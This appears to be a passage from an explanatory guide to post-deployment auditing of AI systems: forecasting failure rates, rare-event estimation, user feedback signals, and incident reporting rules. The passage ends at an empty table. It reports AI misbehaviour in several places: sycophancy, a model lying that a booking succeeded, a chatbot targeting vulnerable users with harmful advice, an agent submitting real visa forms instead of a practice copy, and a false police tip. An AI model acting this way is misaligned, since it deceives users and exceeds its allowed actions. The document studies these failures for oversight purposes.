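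$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{live rate}} = \frac{\text{replay of old traffic}}{\text{replay of new traffic}} \times \frac{\text{replay of new traffic}}{\text{live rate}}$$

The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is good news for OpenAI, because it can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the two ratios can cancel out, so an accurate forecast may contain two large errors.

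### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors can't get OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in live traffic. 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

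Williams and colleagues ran a version of the test with three models. The average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower live rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat is much less useful for estimating the failure rates of AI agents. About two thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

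An outsider could therefore use WildChat to learn which ordinary chat failures are common and which are rare, but should not use it to decide whether a small improvement is real. All the checks against live traffic involved OpenAI's models, so the errors for other companies' models could be larger.

A company with no suitable old conversations can simulate customers instead. At Nubank, a Brazilian bank, one AI model plays the customer, the bank's support agent responds, and a simulator imitates the bank's systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a high correlation between simulated and live scores, but across only four versions of the agent. Nubank sensibly uses the simulation only to choose which versions to test in randomised live trials. In one of these trials, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that ended without a request for human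 help by 8.8 percentage points.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary sample

A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. There are three ways to do better, and each requires some extra knowledge.

#### Checking risky cases more often

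An auditor who knows roughly where the failures are can sample more heavily there and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose a service has a million conversations with 100 failures, and a rough risk score picks out 10,000 conversations that contain 80 of them. A simple random sample of 10,000 would include about one failure. A sample of 5,000 risky conversations and 5,000 of the other 990,000 would include about 40.

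To correct for the imbalance, the auditor weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Each failure from the risky group therefore counts as two, and each from the low-risk group counts as 198. The method is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. The auditor will probably find no failures in the low-risk group and estimate a total of about 80. Finding one there would raise the estimate to about 278.

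Pinterest samples in a similar way, using both the number of views and a risk score. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In their simulation, using the score moderately narrowed the 95% range by 46%, but using it very aggressively made the range nearly three times as wide as moderate use did. Every case should also have some chance of selection, whatever its score, because no correction can recover failures that could never have been sampled.

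#### Making the model fail more often

A model can give many different replies to the same prompt, and the harmful ones may be rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model gave its most likely reply, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

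To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, and then corrected for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and each such reply is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 replies from the altered model will include about 100 harmful ones, and the estimated rate for the original model is $0.2/2{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 replies, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with the original model.

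This works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has an unusual failure that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually miss it. Mixing in some of the original model's behaviour reduces this risk. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure.

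Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could not use them on a model available only through a company's website. They also estimate the risk for a given prompt, so to get a failure rate in live use, the auditor has to know how often people send such prompts.

#### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model will misbehave, even if it never does so in the test. They convert this into a score,

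$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and look at the ten prompts with the highest scores. For many kinds of behaviour, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line, so they extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of causing misbehaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. When prompts become ten times as rare, the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a $10^{-2.7}$ chance, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least a $10^{-1.8}$ chance, or 1.7%. Developers can therefore use a test of 1,000 prompts, even one with no visible failures, to predict that a larger deployment would include a prompt that fails regularly.

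In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. They did not test deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they assumed that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

That assumption is a serious weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that live use can include a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test and far more dangerous than anything in it. The scores of ordinary prompts may give no sign of such prompts.

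Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecasts become accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The method could be useful to developers, but an auditor should be cautious about a forecast that the developer has trained the model to satisfy, and should test it on prompts unlike those used in training.

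### Whether the model or its users changed

The measured failure rate can drift even if nobody releases a new version. The system may have changed, perhaps through new instructions or a different search tool. Users may have started asking for different things, or the grader may have changed.

The grader is the easiest to check. The auditor can rerun it on old responses, and if it now flags more of them, the grader has drifted. Pinterest relabels the same sample whenever its figures change enough to trigger an alert, and experts review the posts that affected the result most. Dobi and colleagues are especially suspicious of sudden rises, because a grader's mistakes tend to raise the measured rate of a rare problem.

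To separate changes in the system from changes in its users, the auditor can replay both old and new conversations through both the old and the new system. Here are invented results, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| | Old conversations | New conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 20 | 40 |
| New system | 30 | 60 |

The rate has tripled, from 20 to 60. The new system fails 1.5 times as often as the old one on the same conversations, and the new conversations lead to twice as many failures as the old ones on the same system. Changes in use therefore account for more of the rise, and restoring the old system would reduce the rate only to 40.

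If the new system instead failed 90 times per 100,000 on new conversations, its failure rate would be 1.5 times the old system's on old conversations but 2.25 times on new ones. This might happen if, for example, users had begun asking for a task that only the new system attempts. No single division of the increase in failures between the new system and the change in users would then be correct. Old conversations also contain the old system's replies, which influenced what users said next, so some of the apparent change in users may come from the system.

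If the old system is no longer available, the auditor can replay the same set of conversations every week. Because the users' messages don't change, any change in the results must come from the system, the replay environment, the grader or chance. The auditor can also compare failure rates within each topic. If the system fails on medical questions as often as before but their share of traffic has doubled, the overall failure rate can rise even though the system has not become worse on any topic.

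When failures are rare, chance can often explain a change in the measured rate. If a weekly sample of 100,000 responses contains ten failures, the next week's count would have to more than double to clearly exceed random variation. Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5–6.5%, but it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy and samples risky posts more heavily. A team with a smaller budget can combine several weeks of data, but it will then take longer to notice a real change.

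## Reading what users say and do

Users react to anything that annoys, surprises or pleases them, so an auditor can use their reactions to find failures that no grader checks for. But these reactions don't directly measure whether an output was right.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-up | Whether the user liked the answer at the time | Few people rate answers, and a pleasant wrong answer can score well |
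| Complaint | A problem that the user thought worth reporting | Price rises and press coverage also produce complaints |
| Correction | A mismatch between the answer and what the user wanted or believed | The user may be the one who is wrong |
| Repeated or reworded request | The first answer did not do the job | Some users just want several versions |
| Abandonment | The user stopped | People leave after perfect answers as well as hopeless ones |
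| Change in tone | Growing frustration or distress | The cause may lie outside the conversation |

Combining signals makes them easier to interpret. Someone who copies a block of code and leaves probably got what they wanted, while someone who rewords a request three times and leaves probably didn't.

### Which failures users can recognise

Some failures are obvious immediately, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English reply. Others become obvious only when the user acts on the answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The user discovered this by running it, so a thumbs-up given before then would have been mistaken.

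Users may never recognise an invented fact, and they rarely spot a mistranslation. Errors that users enjoy, such as praise for a bad decision, are an even bigger problem for an auditor because they can raise user ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because of its *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well.

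OpenAI's offline tests, which involve no users, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. In a small randomised comparison, the people who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model before release thought its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over their misgivings and released the model.

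The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that people posted examples online, including some in which the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

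OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a fuller account, it suggested that several changes released at once had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse. That is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Because the company released the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

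User reactions therefore supported the release at first and later helped to end it. People in the randomised comparison mostly judged answers to their own questions, while people posting online judged the model's general behaviour. Those posting online could also see one another's examples, and some deliberately provoked the model to see how far it would go. OpenAI has since said it will let such qualitative concerns block a release even when the ratings look good.

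### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

A few months later, Anthropic's users noticed a problem that its tests had missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it to three separate faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

- *Wrong servers.* From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much worse, and the figure reached 16% in the worst hour.
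- *Corrupted output.* From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- *A compiler fault.* New code exposed an old fault in the software that translates programs into instructions for Google's chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

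About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. This caution was understandable, because complaints that a model has become worse often prove unfounded, as Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

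Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may show little change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic could therefore learn of a problem from a user's report, which could also give its engineers an example to examine.

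Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect that day's change. If faulty servers handle 1% of requests and receive 10% of complaints, total complaints are only about 10% higher than they would be without the fault, which is easy to mistake for chance. But a request to a faulty server is 11 times as likely to lead to a complaint as a request to a healthy one. A developer that logs which server and software version produced each answer can compare complaint rates even if most complaints are unfounded, because those should be spread evenly across the servers.

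Users' reactions worked better here than in OpenAI's comparison mainly because the error bothered the people who saw it. Many were programmers, who could see that their code did not run and remember that the same model had done better the week before. In OpenAI's comparison, the error was pleasant, and most people had no independent way to check the advice they got. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn good ratings, then used ratings as part of the evidence that it was ready for release.

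### Similar cases in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults that affected Claude Code users in spring 2026, this time in the product built around the model. The first arose after users complained that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic responded on 4 March by reducing the default amount of reasoning, but other users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default. An auditor who looked only at whether users changed the setting might have concluded that they were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

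The second fault made Claude forgetful. Anthropic had meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but from 26 March the software deleted it again at every later turn. The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and staff who used the product. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. The third fault was an instruction to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

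Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible, but it had been looking into reports since early March. Fortune (2026) reported that by late April several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A slow response can reduce the feedback a company receives, because users who leave stop sending reports.

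Complaints can also lead developers to find a failure that users didn't describe. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that replies in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was about 78 times that in other responses.

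The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality. These mentions are mostly harmless, but the same steps could expose a more serious habit. Users report something odd, the developer counts how often it occurs, and an uneven distribution points to the cause. This process can be slow, however. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

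### Searching conversations that go badly

Many users never complain. Sheahan's paper describes how OpenAI looks for failures in their conversations too. A reasoning model searches past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, using only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, without needing to be told which failures to expect. It quotes its evidence and scores the severity from 0 to 7. AI models then group similar cases to reveal patterns.

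| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted |
|---|---|
| Named the wrong earthquake and insisted there had been no recent one nearby | Questioned the answer several times |
| Promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress | Waited for hours and became frustrated |
| Ended eight replies in a row by offering to continue instead of just doing the next step | Told it to stop |
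| Wrote a polished request for a gift card, a common feature of romance scams | Did not complain, but the drafts expressed distress |

Catching the gift-card case was partly luck, as Sheahan acknowledges. The grader flagged it because the user mentioned their own distress in messages meant for somebody else, so it might have missed a calmer scammer.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Reviewing these conversations is therefore a more efficient way to find violations, but most violations could still be elsewhere. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewing only the 10,000 would cover 200 violations and miss 900, including any in which bad advice pleased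 the user. An auditor therefore also needs a random sample of conversations with contented users.

The results also depend on the grader's ability. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and judged their severity better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this kind of audit. False alarms will probably make up a larger share of the flags in live traffic, where problems are rarer than in the test set. The grader might also judge a reply more harshly because it upset the user. To check for this, an auditor could have a second grader judge the same replies without seeing the user's reaction.

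To check the method, OpenAI compared its results for three models. The graders found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone. The tone result matched public complaints that GPT-5 seemed less warm. The match is encouraging, although rediscovering known differences is easier than finding unknown ones.

### Errors that users like

Experiments confirm that people tend to rate flattering answers highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a person whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight turns.

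Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the study gives percentages, they also trusted the model 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live conversations, participants who got sycophantic replies felt 25% more in the right about the dispute and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

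Quality ratings in the live conversations differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is a modest difference for one person, but in a randomised comparison with thousands of users it would make the flattering version look clearly better.

The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. For the live conversations in their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Neither version was told to work out who was right, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being scolded. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

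### When a signal becomes a target

A rating is useful to an auditor as long as good work is the main way to get a high one. But training a model on ratings rewards any behaviour that raises them. Suppose users are mistaken about something important in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and they give a thumbs-up to 40% of replies that correct them and 80% of all other replies.

| | Before training on ratings | After |
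|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users whom the model corrects | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Thumbs-up from mistaken users | 48 | 80 |
| Thumbs-up from everyone else | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Overall approval | 76.8% | 80.0% |

Users now rate the model more highly, even though it has become much worse for the people who most needed its help. A fall in ratings would have been a reasonable sign of trouble before the training, but afterwards the ratings mainly show that the training worked. Choosing between finished versions by their ratings has a similar but weaker effect, because it favours whichever version pleases people most.

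Training on ratings can also teach a model to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

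In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before the training. An average user rating would not reveal the problem either, because 98% of users were getting good advice.

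The obvious remedies helped only partly. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful examples, the booking assistant stopped lying but talked more users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour but improved its test scores. These experiments show that such manipulation can arise, but not how often it does in practice, because all the users were simulated and the researchers designed the tasks to reward manipulation.

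An auditor needs at least one signal that the developer has not used in training or in choosing what to release. Developers can still learn from ratings, which OpenAI says are often useful. The auditor could check whether the airline has a reservation for the booking assistant's customer or, for personal advice, ask users a month later whether they regret following it. OpenAI says it does not use users' mood as a training target. Its search for failures depends on this, because a model trained to keep people cheerful could misbehave just as often while leaving the search fewer conversations to examine.

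### Reports that outsiders can collect

The developer holds most of these signals. Outsiders see mainly what people post online, and people tend to post about failures that are funny, shocking or common. The flattering GPT-4o was all three, and Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts helped bring a quick response by showing OpenAI how many people had the same problem. They contrast this with Reddit posts about people who developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those posts spread as individual stories and did not lead to a similarly quick response, although that October OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

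Dai and colleagues proposed *aggregated individual reporting* in 2025. People affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they reveal a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an independent body. Incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect separate news events about many different systems. Dai and colleagues know of no such reporting scheme in mainstream use for AI.

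The closest model is the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later combined the reports and found that the added risk seemed to be limited to younger men. The US consumer finance regulator does much less with the complaints it receives. It passes each one to the company concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing them together.

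Combined reports can provide evidence about groups even when many failures go unreported. Suppose one group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but files 30% of the reports of unfair treatment by its algorithm. Its members file 3.9 times as many reports per person as everyone else. If they are at most twice as likely to report a given problem, they must have at least 1.9 times as many problems per person. This conclusion depends on the assumption about reporting, which the reporting system's administrator should state openly and test where possible.

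The main benefit for outsiders would be evidence that the developer can't withhold. For example, ride-hailing drivers pooled their pay records through a tool called FairFare, and the statistics contributed to new legislation. But an outside administrator usually doesn't know how many people used the system or when the developer changed it, and can't fix the problems it finds. Organised groups could flood a scheme with false reports, and many people who are harmed might never hear of it. Independent projects also often close when their funding runs out.

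Flattery would remain hard to detect, because a contented user has no reason to report it. But the proposal also allows reports from friends and relatives. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a chatbot has been telling a user for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The user's partner can't press thumbs-down in that conversation, but could file a report.

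## Collecting incident reports

Outsiders can report an AI failure only if someone has set up a system to receive reports, and that system's rules largely determine which failures anyone can study later. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but state officials said the break-in did not qualify.

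### Choosing the rules

The designer of a reporting system first has to decide what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Some systems are meant for learning how to prevent the next failure, while others are meant for accountability, which means correcting or punishing those responsible for the last one. Few do both, because people who expect a fine have a good reason not to report failures, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

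Different people also know about different failures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of the reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7% of the total. With AI, the developer has the model's logs, the business using the model knows what task it assigned, and the injured person may be the only one who knows about the harm. Anyone can download and run an open model, and its developer may see none of that use. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue that reporting should extend to everyone in the supply chain.

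An incident reporting system also needs a rule about how close to harm an event must come for the system to collect it. If a company gives an AI agent a bank account password it doesn't need, that is a *hazard*. If the agent then tries to send money to a stranger and the bank blocks the payment, that is a *near miss*, and if the payment goes through, it is *harm*. If the system collects only reports of harm, the people running it won't learn about the password until the money has been lost.

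Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete applications for US visas. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of the applications. This could count as 20 incidents or as one incident with 20 consequences. Report forms can avoid this ambiguity by including fields for both the number of events and their suspected common cause.

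Reporting deadlines are hard to set because an incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer reported it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Anthropic could still have met a 15-day legal deadline, because such deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the incident. A deadline of this kind gives companies no incentive to look for incidents, and a company that looks less will have fewer to report. An auditor should therefore ask for all three dates.

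Very short deadlines produce reports that are mostly guesswork. A common solution is to require a brief first notice and a fuller report later. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary version at OpenAI. Any employee can flag a case, and employees whose managers overrule them can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, though the company may issue an early notice. The first six cases it published, in September 2026, included one from October 2025.

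Who receives incident reports affects what people report and what happens next. A regulator can order changes, but people may be afraid to report to it. They have less to fear from a neutral body, though it can only advise. Companies can also report incidents to one another. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but adds that it is unclear how they use it. Whoever the main recipient is, the developer should tell the affected party separately and quickly. For example, a police department that has received a false tip needs to know before acting on it.

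Reporting systems can give reporters one of three levels of protection. In an open system, anyone can learn who filed a report, in a confidential system only the recipient can, and in an anonymous system nobody can. Anonymity prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions, which is a problem because a first report often leaves out details that turn out to matter.

Finally, companies have to save evidence routinely, before they know that anything has gone wrong. If Anthropic had kept its logs for only 30 days, the record of the July tip would have disappeared long before anyone looked for it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving the technical context, such as what users asked, what the agent did and what permissions it had, and the organisational context, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to work. But keeping records longer means holding more of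 users' private data, so a company might keep full records of agents' actions for a year and delete ordinary conversations sooner.

### How aviation collects near misses

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the FAA set up after the 1974 crash near Washington, is the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The FAA had tried to run a similar programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports.

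A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes an unsafe event to NASA and gives a name and telephone number on a detachable strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the reporter for details.
3. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter, keeps no copy, and removes other identifying details.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer.
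5. The anonymised account goes into a public database.

Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who broke a rule can also use the returned strip to avoid a fine or suspension, provided that they filed the report within ten days, broke the rule by accident and had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns about it in some other way. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities. The policy therefore covers honest mistakes that did little damage and would otherwise stay hidden.

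The FAA has other reporting channels. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from flight attendants to the FAA's own employees. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

A reporting system like aviation's would be harder to run for AI. Removing names protects a pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a detailed account of an incident could easily reveal which company was involved. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want flying to be safer, whereas an engineer at an AI company may risk their job to report something that would never have hurt them. And much of the blame for an AI incident falls on the company, which has far more at stake than a pilot facing a suspension. The neutral recipient,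 the follow-up call and the public database transfer most easily.

### The public collections

Until such a system exists, outsiders rely mostly on four public collections, which differ in their sources and in what they count.

| Collection | Source of cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from the public, which editors review | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment |
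| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Automated search of reputable news media | Harm that has occurred, including violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AIAAIC Repository | Submissions from the public | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Records from the AI Incident Database, which it sorts by cause and type of harm | Whatever the AI Incident Database counts |

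The definition used by AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) includes the word "sudden", which fits a crash better than a delusion that develops over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events" but leaves out near misses. None of the collections would probably include the blocked bank payment, because only the company and the bank would know about it.

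An auditor looking for earlier cases of a failure should search the first three collections, since each may have cases the others lack. But finding a case in all three is not much stronger evidence than finding it in one, because the entries may all come from the same newspaper story. The MIT tracker adds labels but no new cases.

Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but say they often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and they rarely have access to a company's logs. The US directory of dam failures, by contrast, combines records from several federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections, so it contains details that no journalist would have.

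### What a missing record proves

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study whether companies monitor their systems after release. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records, leaving out scams, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant. They then used software to search the reports for words suggesting that a company had met various duties. In 77.1% of the incidents, the search found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of the incidents to which the Act's reporting duty would apply.

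These figures describe what published accounts contain, which is mostly what journalists chose to write. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to ask how the software company monitors its product, and companies seldom volunteer that information. If every company monitored its system but only one account in four mentioned it, 75% of the records would still show no evidence of monitoring. In the school-bus case, NHTSA's opening form listed no report from the manufacturer, although Waymo's engineers noticed the rise in illegal passes. Reports to regulators are often confidential, so they may also be missing from public accounts.

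Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents may reflect a gap in public reporting. They still class the 77.1% as "non-compliant", although they have a separate category for insufficient evidence. The label is also legally doubtful, because the EU's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply and many of the incidents happened outside the EU.

The study's other main finding also needs careful interpretation, because it rests on a comparison that is close to circular. Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The study rated 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But the rating depended partly on how the incident came to light, so an incident that internal monitoring detected would tend to count as evidence of monitoring. Companies may also fix many of the problems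 they find before anyone else notices, and those cases never enter the database.

The study shows that the public can learn little about monitoring from incident records. That is a good reason to require companies to disclose how they monitor, but it is not evidence of how many companies monitor at all.

### What the law requires

Three laws in the EU and the United States set out when developers must report serious AI incidents. The EU law has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

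| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
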